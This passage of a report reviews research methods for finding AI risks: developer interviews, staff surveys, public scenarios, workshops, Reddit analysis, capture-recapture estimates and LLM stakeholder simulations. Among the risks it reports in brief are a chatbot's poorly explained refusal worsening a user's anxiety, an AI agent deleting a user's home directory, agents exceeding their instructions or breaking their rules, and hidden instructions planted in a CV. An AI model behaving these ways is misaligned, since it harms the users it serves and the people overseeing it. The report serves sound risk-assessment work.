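Another researcher might code the first quotation as "unrealistic deadlines", which would put the blame on someone else. Researchers on a team therefore check each other's coding. For the IBM study, one researcher coded ten transcripts and drafted a codebook with two colleagues. Two more coders learned the codebook, and the three coders then divided the remaining transcripts, reviewed each other's work and discussed disagreements.

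Researchers can also check their interpretations with the people they interviewed. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of 20 people who build AI agents for software engineering, did this. The researchers stopped interviewing because new themes had become rare after 18 interviews and two more produced no major findings. This rule is reasonable for describing what is typical, but riskier for finding hazards, because the 21st person may be the only one who saw a near miss.

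### What developers put first

Before the IBM interviews, each developer chose the three principles that were most concerning for their product from a list of eight, which included privacy, fairness and accountability. For each principle, they then rated the relevance of the associated risks from IBM's AI Risk Atlas. Lee and colleagues randomly picked five of the relevant risks for the ranking exercise.

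In conversation, the developers raised inaccuracy most often (19 of 35). An agent that works through many steps can turn a small early error into a large one. Sixteen mentioned actions that nobody could explain or trace, and 14 mentioned leaks of confidential or personal information. They also described three risks that the atlas doesn't fully cover: agents breaking the rules set for them, errors building up across components, and delays doing the same. This is a good reason to ask open questions even when a long catalogue is available.

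Leaks ranked highest. Of the 16 developers who had a card about sharing confidential information, 13 put such a card first. One explained that clients always worry about personal information reaching outside tools. The developers ranked a risk higher if it threatened the agent's quality of work, adoption by users, reliability once deployed or compliance with regulations.

They also tended to rank a risk higher if nobody knew how to fix it, and lower if the fix looked easy or they trusted the technology. For example, one developer gave a low rank to agents making mistakes when they call software tools, saying that larger models "don't hallucinate anymore". That rank would be too low if larger models do still hallucinate.

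According to Lee and colleagues, wider effects such as job losses and harm to users' privacy got less attention. The success of the leak cards seems at odds with the point about privacy, though those cards covered company secrets as well as personal data. Privacy seems to have got more attention when a client might complain.

The evidence on jobs is weaker than it looks. Only three developers chose the principle that covers social wellbeing, and only one of them got a card about job losses, which they ranked fourth out of five. The other 34 never had the chance to rank it, though the fact that so few chose the principle is still informative. Another of the three, who worked on a healthcare agent, ranked the loss of human agency first, so developers don't always rank social risks low when they see them.

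Only two developers chose fairness, and each ranked their card about discrimination last. Two people are too few to represent an industry, but a public body that buys an AI assistant shouldn't assume that its supplier gave biased scoring a high priority.

Lee and colleagues think that the developers were aware of the wider harms. The process for finding risks centred on the product and gave developers few ways to consider harms beyond it. Reducing risks also took money and time, and 22 developers mentioned engineering costs. Fifteen said that some risks belonged to another team or fell outside their job. One of them, who described himself as "the tech guy", regarded regulation as somebody else's concern.

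### What laboratory staff worried about

Staff who use AI think more about their own work and their colleagues. At Argonne, Wagman and colleagues surveyed 66 employees between April and June 2024 and interviewed 22 of them. In the survey's open answers, 44% raised concerns about reliability and 42% about privacy or security. About a fifth worried about overreliance on AI, and a similar share about academic publishing. Only 5% mentioned jobs.

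The laboratory has science divisions, which do research, and operations divisions, which cover everything from IT to the fire department. Publishing mattered mostly to the scientists, who worried about fabricated papers and about who would be responsible for a chatbot's mistake. They disagreed about putting unpublished work into commercial chatbots. One would never paste in his code, while another didn't mind because he was about to publish anyway. Several people weren't sure whether uploading a draft counted as a public release, which the laboratory controls.

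Views on AI's effect on jobs differed mainly between technical and less technical roles. A safety manager in operations felt as secure as most of the scientists. An IT worker, also in operations, expected AI to put people out of work, and a communications specialist was alarmed by an AI-generated publication that she felt had plagiarised her ideas. The survey percentages are for all staff combined, so these comparisons rest on what individuals said.

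Both groups worried about overreliance, but people who felt they understood AI worried about others and not themselves. Several singled out hiring unprompted, and one described feeding CVs to a chatbot and letting it decide who was better qualified. Asking managers about shortcuts they have seen colleagues take may therefore be more productive than asking about their own.

Both groups were asked about privacy and security, and all 22 interviewees had some concern, compared with 42% of the people surveyed. People may have mentioned worries in interviews that they hadn't bothered to type, or the more worried people may have volunteered for interviews. The study can't separate these explanations. In either case, an unanswered survey question is weak evidence that someone has no concerns.

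The answers are also dated. Argo ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, and employees might judge the reliability of a current model quite differently. The disagreements about authorship and unpublished data depend less on how good the model is.

### Asking the public about scenarios

People outside the organisation may have little to say about AI risks in general, so a survey can ask them about specific situations instead. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave each of 960 US adults one of 24 short scenarios about an imaginary chatbot called Waso, most of them based on real incidents. Half of the participants saw only the use, such as asking for a nut-free recipe for a friend with an allergy, and had to say what might go wrong. The other half also saw the failure, in this case a recipe containing nuts. Everyone then described a possible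 consequence and rated how likely it was.

When participants gave their opinion of AI's impact before the scenarios, 43% had only positive things to say. The others mostly named broad social problems, such as job losses (13% of all answers), environmental damage (12%) and the loss of creativity or critical thinking (10%). In response to the scenarios, participants named a much wider range of risks, including injury, financial loss, legal trouble and punishment for using AI where it wasn't allowed.

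The risks participants named depended more on the setting than on the type of failure. In one scenario, Waso says that no African country's name begins with K, which would spoil a trivia quiz. Li and colleagues classify both this error and the recipe with nuts as lapses in common sense. Participants associated the quiz with wasted time and false beliefs, and the recipe with bodily injury. They also named similar risks whether or not they had read about the failure, so a description of the use was often enough for them to identify risks.

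However, each participant saw only one scenario, so the range widened across the whole sample partly because different people were thinking about different situations. The study doesn't show that any one person's list became longer. The questions also differed, with the general one asking for opinions of AI and the later ones asking directly for failures and consequences. An institution that wants the same breadth would need to write many scenarios.

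Even with 24 scenarios, participants rarely mentioned problems that begin before anyone uses the chatbot, such as how developers collect training data. They mostly described problems a user can see, such as invented facts and poor writing. People who didn't use generative AI mentioned data collection more often, and it may have been one reason some of them avoided the technology. These non-users made up only 6.5% of the sample, and a survey that recruits mainly enthusiasts will collect fewer mentions of the issue. Participants also rarely mentioned malicious use, possibly because most scenarios cast them as the user and few people imagine themselves doing harm.

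### Why severe risks can look unlikely

Participants rated most of the risks they described as likely, but they tended to rate physical harms as less likely. Li and colleagues suggest that people may see more severe risks as less likely. The scenario questions asked about likelihood but not severity, so this explanation assumes that physical harms are more severe than the other risks.

The low ratings for physical harm may be accurate, since it is the least common type of harm in publicly reported incidents. People may also take more care when the stakes are high. One participant had asked AI for recipes but wouldn't do so for a friend with an allergy, because a mistake could be fatal. If many people reasoned like this, their low ratings already reflect the precautions they take. An organisation that dropped such a precaution because of the low ratings would make the harm more likely.

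Scenarios may also raise risk ratings. An earlier survey about chatbots found that people considered most risks unlikely. Li and colleagues think their own participants disagreed because stories made the risks easier to relate to, and that this may be more realistic. But a vivid story can also make a rare event feel common, so it seems safer to use scenarios to list risks and to estimate their probabilities separately.

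### Learning from people whom chatbots have harmed

Some people can describe risks from their own experience instead of responding to a hypothetical scenario. In *From Lived Experience to Insight*, Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2024) surveyed 283 people with personal experience of mental health problems, nearly all of whom they had screened for a bad psychological experience with an AI chatbot. Participants described what the chatbot did, their circumstances at the time and how it affected them. The researchers coded these accounts into a taxonomy of 19 AI behaviours, 21 psychological impacts and 15 contexts. They then held three one-hour workshops with seven experts from an advisory board, who had mental health experience of their own and represented larger communities. The experts reviewed the taxonomy, chose the most important risks and suggested ways to reduce them.

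The taxonomy includes behaviours that had received little study, such as emotional insensitivity, erasure (removing or obscuring information) and refusing to help. Developers often intend refusal as a safeguard, but when one participant asked for ways to reduce anxiety, the chatbot's poorly explained refusal made the anxiety worse. A test that counted every refusal as a success would miss this kind of harm.

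The context categories may be the more useful addition. Chandra and colleagues combined survey answers into short stories to show that one behaviour can affect people differently. In two of the stories, a chatbot makes a harmful suggestion. John, who is restless but coping, loses trust in the chatbot. Leah, who is struggling with her body image, suffers physical harm after the chatbot tells her to "regain discipline". These cases could easily become one entry in a register with columns only for source, event and consequence. Adding the circumstances of the person affected would keep them separate.

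The workshops exposed a conflict that the taxonomy doesn't resolve. One expert wanted filters to stop chatbots from engaging with any request for medical advice, but survey participants had described refusals as harmful. The group's suggestions point to a compromise in which the chatbot acknowledges the person's feelings, explains what it can't do and directs them to help they can reach. Seven people approved of this approach, but their approval doesn't show that it would work.

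Just over half of the reported experiences interfered with daily activities. This figure can't be generalised to all chatbot users, because the researchers looked for people who had already had a bad experience. It is also impossible to tell from the accounts how much of the distress the chatbot caused, since some of it may have been there already. The accounts are most useful for identifying risks to investigate.

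### Employer pressure and stated priorities

Self-selection affects the workplace studies as well. The IBM developers all had experience reducing risks in agents, so colleagues who pay less attention to risk may have had even less to say about social harms. At Argonne, most participants were early adopters, and 18 of the 40 survey respondents invited to an interview didn't take part.

Employees may also be less candid when their employer is involved in the study. The researcher who interviewed the IBM developers worked at IBM at the time, as did the three people who coded the transcripts. Lee and colleagues removed names and had researchers from outside the company help to develop the themes, which probably did more to reduce bias in the analysis than to encourage candour in the interviews. They also published each participant's job title and product area, which together might identify the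 participant to a close colleague. The Argonne study was a collaboration with the IT group that ran Argo, so some staff may have softened their criticism of it.

These pressures may be stronger at a company that builds frontier models, where raising a doubt about safety can call the next release into question. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer's policy on raising concerns because it guarantees neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation. An outside interviewer who keeps the recordings from the company and reports only combined answers would help, although members of a five-person team may still guess who said what.

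Even an honest answer may differ from what people do. Moving a card to the top of a board takes little effort, whereas fixing the problem takes engineers away from other work. One IBM developer ranked data leaks first and second, but also said that the team had limited engineering capacity and "prioritized other functionalities first". The ranking reflects what the developer considered important, but a researcher would need the team's work schedule to see what it treated as urgent.

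The public body could make a similar comparison by asking managers how many low-scoring applications they read for their last vacancy, then checking the log to see how many they opened. If managers say they read most of them and the log shows 20 out of 200, the register should include both the managers' answer and the logged count.

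## Why novel risks are missed and how to detect the gaps

A log of opened applications can correct what managers say about a risk already on the register, but it doesn't help with a risk nobody has raised, because nobody would know which log to check. The job-application workshop, for example, included no rejected applicants, so any risk that only they know about is missing from the register, and nothing in the register shows that it is missing.

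### Eight workshops on chatbot companions

Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, used the results of eight workshops in which 45 AI practitioners listed the risks of a chatbot that offers companionship and emotional support. The sessions imitated the early risk workshops that companies and public institutions hold internally. Each session had four to seven participants and lasted an hour and 45 minutes. Participants had no list of risks to read first, and they identified 244 distinct risks.

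The eight sessions were part of a larger series held in Cambridge, Oxford and London in 2025, which Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) describe in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*. Participants listed impacts, grouped them and proposed fixes. The organisers asked them to think like developers at the company that makes the chatbot, and to name risks the team could realistically address. For example, "mental health" was too vague, but "sycophantic relationships with the companion" was specific enough.

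The group was more varied than most company meetings, with software developers, auditors, psychology researchers and civil society representatives who spoke for vulnerable groups. But everyone had a degree and used chatbot companions, 60% worked or studied in computing, AI or data science, and only one person gave an age of 45 or over.

The best indication of what they listed is a sample of 20 that Zhou and colleagues drew from the top-ranked risks for a later experiment. Eight concern people's relationship with the chatbot, such as loneliness and false intimacy. Six concern the technology, including well-known problems such as hacking, invented facts and biased training data. The other six concern society, three of them about law and accountability. None of the 20 mentions jobs, energy use, children or a user in crisis who turns to the chatbot for help, though some of the other 224 may.

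Zhou and colleagues argue that people in such workshops fall back on familiar subjects like privacy and security, and overlook indirect or systemic harms. The sample only partly supports this, since just two of the 20 risks are about privacy or security and several are about society. Govers and colleagues also found that the risks participants identified were more systemic than those their AI tool suggested. The participants' risks do seem familiar, though, since five raters gave those from chatbot teams without AI help an average score of 1.8 on a scale from 1 (mundane) to 3 (imaginative).

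### What stops people from naming a risk

When asked what could go wrong, people first recall examples they have read about recently or seen often, and each example reminds them of similar ones. In the job-application workshop, several people independently wrote "bias", which is a real risk but one they had already read about in newspapers. A group can use up most of its time recalling familiar risks, and participants in the study by Govers and colleagues reported getting stuck.

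A list that the organiser hands out can also narrow the search. Zhou and colleagues gave the practitioners' sample of 20 risks to five teams of young chatbot users, who extended it with a Futures Wheel. These teams averaged 15.6 risks each, but none concerned failures of the AI system itself. Teams that started from a list generated by language models averaged 3.5 risks of that kind. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the practitioners' list anchored people on conventional risks, though with only 11 teams, chance may explain some of the difference. The teams may also have seen invented facts on the list and assumed that someone had already dealt with technical faults. If so, a list can discourage people from adding risks on subjects it already covers, as well as prompt them to add similar ones.

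Developers show a more extreme version of this when they document their models. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović et al., 2025) collected 461,181 model cards, which developers use to describe their models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and 96% of those sections were exact duplicates. In 52,983 cases the developer had left the template's request for risk details in place. Copying takes less thought than anchoring but has a similar effect, because the copies also omit any risks the first author left out.

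Groups can lose ideas because only one person can speak at a time, and the others forget their ideas or drop them while they wait. Psychologists call this production blocking. People also hold back ideas that might sound foolish. Having people list ideas silently first helps with both problems, but the group still decides afterwards which ideas to develop. In the version of the Futures Wheel that Govers and colleagues describe, participants add a first-round impact only if everyone agrees that it is plausible. An unusual failure that one specialist knows about could therefore be left out because others have never heard of it.

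Better discussion among the same seven people wouldn't supply knowledge that none of them has. The managers in the job-application case know how they read a shortlist, but not what it is like to apply for 30 jobs and hear nothing. An equality adviser can speak for applicants in general but may not know, for example, that a popular CV template confuses the assistant.

Expertise can also be too narrow, even in a group of the right size, because people notice the failures they were trained to look for. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that company initiatives and the technical literature have covered other AI risks at the expense of threats to cognitive and mental health. In Govers and colleagues' series, teams that discussed an AI system for allocating kidneys produced fewer ideas than those discussing the chatbot, probably because few participants knew much about transplants. Instructions can further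 narrow the range of risks people name. For example, participants who must name risks that a developer could fix have a good reason to leave out unemployment.

Sometimes a person knows about a risk and decides not to mention it. The recruitment clerk who blames the hiring target set by the head of HR would suffer for it immediately, while the benefit would go to applicants she will never meet. The eight workshops can't show how many risks go unmentioned for this reason, because Govers and colleagues deliberately recruited individuals instead of existing teams to avoid the effects of prior relationships. They left the influence of leadership and power to future research. A real team with its manager present would probably hold back more than these strangers did.

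### The Collingridge dilemma

A diverse and candid group would still face a problem of timing. Early in a technology's life, people can change it fairly easily but know little about its effects. By the time they know the effects, they have built habits, contracts and other systems around it, and it is hard to change. This is the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who wrote about the social control of technology. Before the public body bought its assistant, it could have insisted on a log of every use and advance notice of every update, but no manager had yet used the assistant to sift applications, so nobody had a reason to ask for either.

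*Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia et al., 2026) links the dilemma to known limits of human judgement. People undervalue distant outcomes, misread systems with feedback, overlook cascading failures and neglect rare but extreme events. They also think more abstractly about the distant future. Someone may foresee "damage to trust in public services" without seeing the chain of events that would cause it, which makes the damage hard to prevent.

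Fröhling and colleagues ran Futures Wheel sessions with 42 experts and 42 laypeople on four AI products, ranging in maturity from a chatbot companion to an end-of-life guidance app that existed only as a concept. For one of the products, only 24% of the risks participants identified were systemic, meaning that they could spread widely through society, even though some participants could ask an AI tool for suggestions. Raters tended to consider the experts' risks likely, while the laypeople raised more emotionally charged concerns. Inviting laypeople would therefore add different concerns to a list of risks, but it wouldn't necessarily help a group anticipate risks further ahead.

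The dilemma is a good reason to ask more than once. The public body could hold a session before it signs the contract, another after a pilot and a short one after each major update. It could also sign a one-year contract, which costs more per year but lets the body act on what it learns.

### What catalogues and incident databases leave out

A risk taxonomy helps a group remember the risks it lists, but somebody has to notice a risk and write about it before it can be listed. Ziosi and colleagues relay a warning that taxonomies can give a misleading sense of completeness when there is no data to check them against. The AI Risk Repository shows how this could happen. It contained 967 risks when Rao and colleagues used it, and a team that had worked through them all would have felt that its review was complete. The repository has since grown by more than three-quarters, although some of the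 additions surely repeat older entries in other words.

Incident databases are useful because they record harms that happened, including any that experts had not imagined. Rao and colleagues compared three sources: the risks in developers' model cards, the risks in the AI Risk Repository, which come from researchers, and 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database. Bias and toxic content made up 44% of developers' risk mentions and 27% of incidents. Failures or limits of the model made up 37% of developers' risk mentions and 24% of incidents. The sources differ more on the following categories.

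| Category | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers have a blind spot for malicious use and misinformation. The evidence about developers is fairly convincing, although a risk listed in a widely copied card is counted many times. The evidence about researchers is weaker because the sources count different things. A framework lists kinds of risk and a database lists events, so a thousand deepfake scams might add a thousand entries to a database but only one to a framework. That difference could easily explain the gap between 17% and 22%.

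The incident figures are also a poor standard for judging the others. Volunteers build the AI Incident Database from news reports, and the 869 incidents came from 4,406 reports. Journalists readily cover a fake video of a politician, but when nobody opens a qualified applicant's application, neither the applicant nor a journalist is likely to find out. Rao and colleagues themselves defend researchers' interest in socioeconomic harm by arguing that slow harms are difficult to trace and less likely to reach the news.

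More thorough reporting would correct some of this, but it can't record something that has never happened. Ziosi and colleagues treat identifying unprecedented events as an open problem.

### What users report without being asked

People also describe AI problems online without being asked. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, collected 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots, covering November 2022 to June 2025. They used a language model to extract the risks and sort them into seven categories from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. On average across the chatbots, 61.3% of the reports were about validity and reliability, such as wrong or inconsistent answers. Fairness accounted for about 4.5% of all reported risks, privacy for 3.9% and explainability for 1.2%.

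These users' priorities look almost the reverse of those in the model cards, where bias came first. Li, Ma and colleagues suggest that people report what they notice in daily use. An unfair score is harder to notice than a wrong answer, especially if the person it harms never sees the chatbot, so the figure for fairness is a poor measure of how often chatbots are unfair.

The individual posts are more informative than the percentages. One user with cancer was hurt when a chatbot hinted that better diet and exercise could have prevented it. Another compared a model update to "watching a friend being slowly lobotomized". The language model classified the second post under safety because the researchers had told it to use only the seven official categories. A procedure like that can only find new examples of existing categories.

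Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, derived categories of AI harm from Reddit posts. They used a language model to filter 5.7 million posts from January 2025 to June 2026 down to 575,000 about AI harms, and then to build a taxonomy of 12 categories and 47 subcategories from those posts. The taxonomy fully covered 13 of the AI Risk Repository's 24 subdomains, partly covered eight and missed three, including the welfare of AI systems and the concentration of power. They also found harms that matched none of the 24, such as unfair pay algorithms for gig workers, the burden of adopting AI at work too early, and grief when a company discontinues an AI companion.

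Rowe and colleagues looked for grief in the repository's headings and their descriptions, so one of the hundreds of individual risks listed under those headings may still cover it. Some people had also noticed the risk already, even though it was missing from the headings of a major catalogue. The practitioners' sample of 20 includes the risk that users "may feel harmed if the chatbot changes", and the user with the "lobotomized" friend had already described the experience.

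Reddit has its own gaps, since its users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. User frustration was the most common category, at 45% of posts, and many of those were routine complaints about the product. The selection method is a more serious problem for novel risks. Rowe and colleagues ranked about 43,000 concepts by how many posts mentioned them and built the taxonomy from the top 20,000. This works well for problems that thousands of people share, but it tends to miss the first report of a new one. They found posts on some of the missing subjects, but too few to justify a category.

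For the public body, the useful part may be the subcategory on automated hiring, where job applicants complain about one-way video interviews with AI, unexplained criteria and a lack of adjustments for disabled people. Reading a hundred of these posts would take an afternoon and give the body some idea of what the missing applicants might have said.

### Estimating how many risks are missing

Comparing lists can show that a risk is missing. To estimate how many are missing, an organisation could borrow capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals they can't see all at once. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If 30% of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about 30% of the fish in the lake. The application to AI risks is illustrative and isn't an established practice.

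Suppose the public body holds two independent workshops. The first lists 40 risks, the second lists 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The second workshop has found 12 of the first one's 40 risks, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the risks there are, its own 30 must be 30% of the total, which is therefore 100. In general, if the workshops list *n*₁ and *n*₂ risks and share *m*, the estimated total is:

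$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{40 \times 30}{12} = 100$$

Together the workshops found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 risks, so about 42 are missing. This figure is rough because, with such small numbers, chance alone could put the estimated total between about 65 and 135.

The method assumes that when one workshop finds a risk, the other is no more likely to find it. That is rarely true, because both groups read the same news and leave out the same people. Suppose there are 100 risks, 50 obvious and 50 obscure, and each workshop has a 60% chance of finding each obvious risk but only a 10% chance of finding each obscure one. On average, each workshop will list 35 risks, and they will share 18.5. The formula then gives 35 × 35 ÷ 18.5, or about 66. The body would think it had missed about 15 risks when it had really missed about 48. Risks that neither group could ever find don't affect the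 estimate.

Matching the lists is another source of error. If the person comparing them decides that three of the 12 shared risks are different, the estimate rises from 100 to 133. Risks can overlap even within one list. The practitioners' sample of 20 includes both "difficulties in legislating effectively" and ignorance that may prevent effective legislation.

In the London blood-thinning workshops, one group listed 61 risks and the other listed 72. Each group missed more than half of the other's list, so they shared at most 30 risks. With an overlap of 30, the formula gives an estimate of about 146 risks in total, of which the two groups had found 103. A smaller overlap would raise the estimate.

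The most useful response is to make the second workshop as different as possible, with other participants, another leader and no shared checklist. However, if the second group consists only of security specialists, for example, the overlap may be small because they were looking for different things, and the estimate will be too high. The count also doesn't measure severity, so the body can't use it to determine whether the missing 42 risks are all minor or include one that leads to a court case.

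A simpler test is to count how often real problems fit none of the categories on a list. For *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of risk warnings for chatbot users, three people independently labelled the problems in 100 real conversations. Only four of their 111 labels (3.6%) were "other". This suggests that the list covers most problems a reader can see in a transcript, but the test doesn't detect problems that appear later, such as a lost job. The result also depends on how broad the categories are, since a list with the single category "harm" would never need "other".

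Checking what a search rejected can be more revealing. Rowe and colleagues report that their filter caught 97% of relevant posts, based on a check of 50 posts it had accepted and 50 it had rejected. These figures imply that about one of the 50 rejected posts was relevant. But in the full collection, rejected posts outnumbered accepted ones by about nine to one. If one in 50 of those rejected posts was relevant, the filter missed around 100,000 relevant posts and caught closer to 80%. A single post is weak evidence for either percentage, which is a reason to check many more of the rejected ones. The public body could similarly read a random sample of staff prompts that nobody had flagged.

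### When the list is too long

All of these methods encourage longer lists. A group that has run out of plausible risks can still add far-fetched ones, such as a solar storm that corrupts the scores or a manager who falls in love with the assistant. Each entry takes time to review, and a decision maker who has read several far-fetched ones may not take a plausible one seriously.

Padding also inflates the capture-recapture estimate. Suppose each workshop adds 20 different fanciful risks to its earlier list. The lists now have 60 and 50 risks but still share only 12, so the estimated total rises from 100 to 250. The body would conclude that it had missed 152 risks instead of 42, though it had learned nothing new about its assistant.

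Deleting every risk that looks unlikely would go too far. Zhou and colleagues' raters tended to give novel risks slightly lower likelihood scores, so this filter would remove a few more of the novel ones. It is better to score plausibility and likelihood separately, as their system does. Plausibility is whether the risk could realistically arise from this use of AI, and likelihood is how probable it is. A hidden instruction in a CV is plausible even if only one applicant in 10,000 tries it. The manager in love has no obvious route to an unfair shortlist, so whoever suggested that risk should have to explain how it could lead to one.

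The body can then move entries that fail this test to a separate list, recording why each was moved and what would bring it back. For example, someone might have dismissed the risk of hidden instructions because the assistant could read only typed text, but that reason would no longer have applied once the assistant began to open attachments.

### Testing scenarios against later events

Institutions can use later events to separate plausible risks from implausible ones, but only if someone has written down what they expect to happen. The claim "Users may feel harmed if the chatbot changes" can't be wrong, because some user will always feel harmed. A falsifiable version would name a product, a period and a number, such as "in the month after the next major update, posts about grief will at least double". Rowe and colleagues later found sudden spikes in posts about the loss of AI companions,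 but the practitioners who raised the risk never had to choose a number, so nobody can say whether their prediction was correct.

In the job-application case, the group suspects that managers reject qualified people without reading their applications. It could predict that if second assessors re-mark 300 rejected applications over the next six months, they will find at least 15 that deserved an interview. Finding 20 would show that the risk is real and give the body a first estimate of its size. If the assessors find none, the true rate is probably below 1%, and the risk can move down the register.

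Such predictions have to be conditional on nothing changing. If managers hear about the test and start to read every application, the prediction will fail because the warning changed their behaviour. One solution is to re-mark applications from before the workshop, since nobody can change those now.

For a rare and severe risk, the prediction has to be about something that should happen before the disaster. One Reddit user in Rowe and colleagues' collection found that an AI agent had deleted their entire home directory. A company worried about agents that exceed their instructions could predict that, in its next 1,000 test runs, at least one agent will delete files outside its assigned folder. If none does, the company should consider that route to disaster less likely. The disaster could still happen, because the agents may behave differently outside the test or cause the same harm in another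 way.

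## Using language models to widen the list of risks

An organisation can only test predictions about risks that somebody has thought of. Language models can suggest hundreds of risks in a few minutes, and they can play the role of people who would never attend a workshop, such as rejected applicants. Researchers have therefore built tools that add a model's suggestions to people's own. The models' suggestions can make lists longer and more varied, but there is much less evidence that they include real risks people would have missed.

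### Earlier tools

*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) used a grid with a row for each group that an AI system affects and a column for each way the system can go wrong. In the grid for hiring, one of five test cases, a cell might combine "applicant" with "wrongly rejected". The tool turns that cell into an unfinished story that begins by asking the reader to imagine being the applicant. The researchers asked 98 crowd workers and GPT-3, an early language model, to complete such stories with a harm, which produced 4,113 harms across the five cases. People and the model contributed similar numbers of unique harms but different types, so the combined list was more varied than either alone.

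Nine specialists in responsible AI reviewed the results and found harms they didn't think they would have come up with themselves. But they also pointed out that somebody now has to review a very long list.

*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool built into the software that people use to write prompts. The tool displays a warning symbol, news reports about similar incidents, and a language model's suggestions of uses, affected people and harms, which the user can edit. In a study of 42 people who build AI prototypes, participants were better at identifying harms on their own after using the tool. This skill is arguably more useful than a long list of harms, because they can apply it to their next project.

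The third tool starts a step earlier, by listing possible uses of a technology. *ExploreGen* (Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to generate uses of facial recognition and classify each one under the EU's AI Act. Compliance experts judged 94.5% of the classifications correct. The researchers had to supply a list of 46 domains, such as education and social media, because the model would otherwise have returned the best-known uses. In the job-application case, a tool like this might have suggested recruitment as a use before any manager tried it.

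Zhou and colleagues argue that all three tools treat the model as a single expert, and that a single expert tends to return risks that are plausible and severe but generic. Govers and colleagues found a similar pattern in their chatbot workshops. Teams with an AI tool listed 96 risks, compared with 80 for teams without one. Raters judged the AI-assisted teams' risks more plausible and more severe, but no more novel.

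### How the small-world method works

To get less generic answers, Zhou and colleagues have a model play many stakeholders and control which of them see each other's ideas. The method has five steps:

1. **Propose roles.** The tool begins with five roles: developer, designer, decision maker, end user and regulator. It has the model play each one and name others whom the system affects or who influence it. The new roles then name more, a procedure called snowballing.
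2. **Merge duplicates.** The tool converts each role into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and merges roles whose numbers are close. "Recruiter" and "hiring officer" would probably become one role. The search stops when no new roles appear or after a set number of rounds.
3. **Link the roles.** If the developer named the IT manager, a link runs from the developer to the IT manager. The tool removes weak links, and also loops, so that ideas travel in one direction. It keeps strong links within clusters of related roles and a few long links between clusters. Networks like this are called small worlds, because most links are local but any two members are only a few steps apart.
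4. **Generate risks.** Each simulated stakeholder lists risks. In the next round it receives the lists of the roles that link to it and produces more. Another copy of the model removes duplicates between rounds.
5. **Rank the risks.** Each role has a score called betweenness centrality, and a risk's score is the sum for all the roles that raised it.

Betweenness centrality measures how often a member of a network lies on the shortest path between two others. For a member *v*, it is

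$$C(v) = \sum_{s,t \neq v} \frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}$$

where σ*ₛₜ* is the number of shortest paths between *s* and *t*, and σ*ₛₜ*(*v*) is the number of those that pass through *v*.

This example uses five people from the job-application case and ignores the direction of the links for simplicity. The supplier's developer, the IT officer and the manager are all linked to one another. The manager is also linked to the recruitment clerk, and the clerk to a rejected applicant. Each pair has only one shortest path, so the calculation only requires counting pairs.

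| Person | Links | Pairs whose shortest path passes through this person | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 3 | Developer–clerk, developer–applicant, IT officer–clerk, IT officer–applicant | 4 |
| Clerk | 2 | Developer–applicant, IT officer–applicant, manager–applicant | 3 |
| Developer | 2 | None | 0 |
| IT officer | 2 | None | 0 |
| Applicant | 1 | None | 0 |

Suppose the developer and the IT officer both raise the risk of a server crash, and only the clerk raises the risk to people with career breaks. Counting links would rank the crash first, by 4 to 2, but the tool uses betweenness, which ranks career breaks first, by 3 to 0. The reasoning is that the clerk connects groups that otherwise have no contact, and so may notice problems that neither group would see alone.

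But the applicant also scores 0, so a risk that only the applicant raised would rank last, tied with the server crash. Betweenness is higher for people who link groups, and the people an AI system harms are often at the edge of the network.

### Novelty scores and what they leave out

Zhou and colleagues first tested the method on the companion chatbot from the eight practitioner workshops. They compared the method with a single prompt that told a model to answer as an expert, and with a group of simulated stakeholders without a designed network. Five AI ethicists rated the risks. The combined score below averages their ratings for plausibility, likelihood, severity, usability and how specific the risk is to this use. All scores are out of five.

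| System | Novelty | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt | 2.32 | 3.29 |
| Simulated stakeholders, no designed network | 2.98 | 3.72 |
| Small world, five fixed roles, betweenness | 2.36 | 3.19 |
| Small world, about 30 fixed roles, betweenness | 3.12 | 3.73 |
| Random network, snowballed roles, betweenness | 3.22 | 3.78 |
| Small world, snowballed roles, number of links | 3.18 | 4.05 |
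| Small world, snowballed roles, betweenness | 3.48 | 3.99 |

The full method, in the last row, scored 1.16 points higher on novelty than the single prompt and 0.5 points higher than the group without a designed network. Most of the gain over the single prompt seems to come from the extra roles. With five fixed roles, the small-world network scored barely higher than the single prompt, while a random network with snowballed roles came within 0.26 points of the full method. An organisation without the software could probably get much of the benefit by asking a model to answer as 30 different people.

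Zhou and colleagues say that the method raised novelty without reducing plausibility or severity. They report those two ratings only as part of the combined score, which rose from 3.29 to 3.99. A large fall in either is therefore unlikely, but the average could hide a small one. They also give no significance tests, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

The more serious problem is that the ethicists rated only the 108 of the practitioners' 244 risks that matched the output of at least one system. This excluded any risk that no practitioner had thought of, so the scores can't show that the method finds risks that practitioners miss. The systems together failed to produce the other 136 practitioner risks, which were more than half of what 45 people had listed in a few hours.

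### The Futures Wheel and the 11 teams

The second evaluation tested whether a model's list helps people think of more risks. It used the Futures Wheel, a pen-and-paper exercise in which participants write a change in the middle of a page and ask, "If this occurs, what happens next?" They write the answers in a ring around the change, then ask the same question about each answer to fill a second ring and a third.

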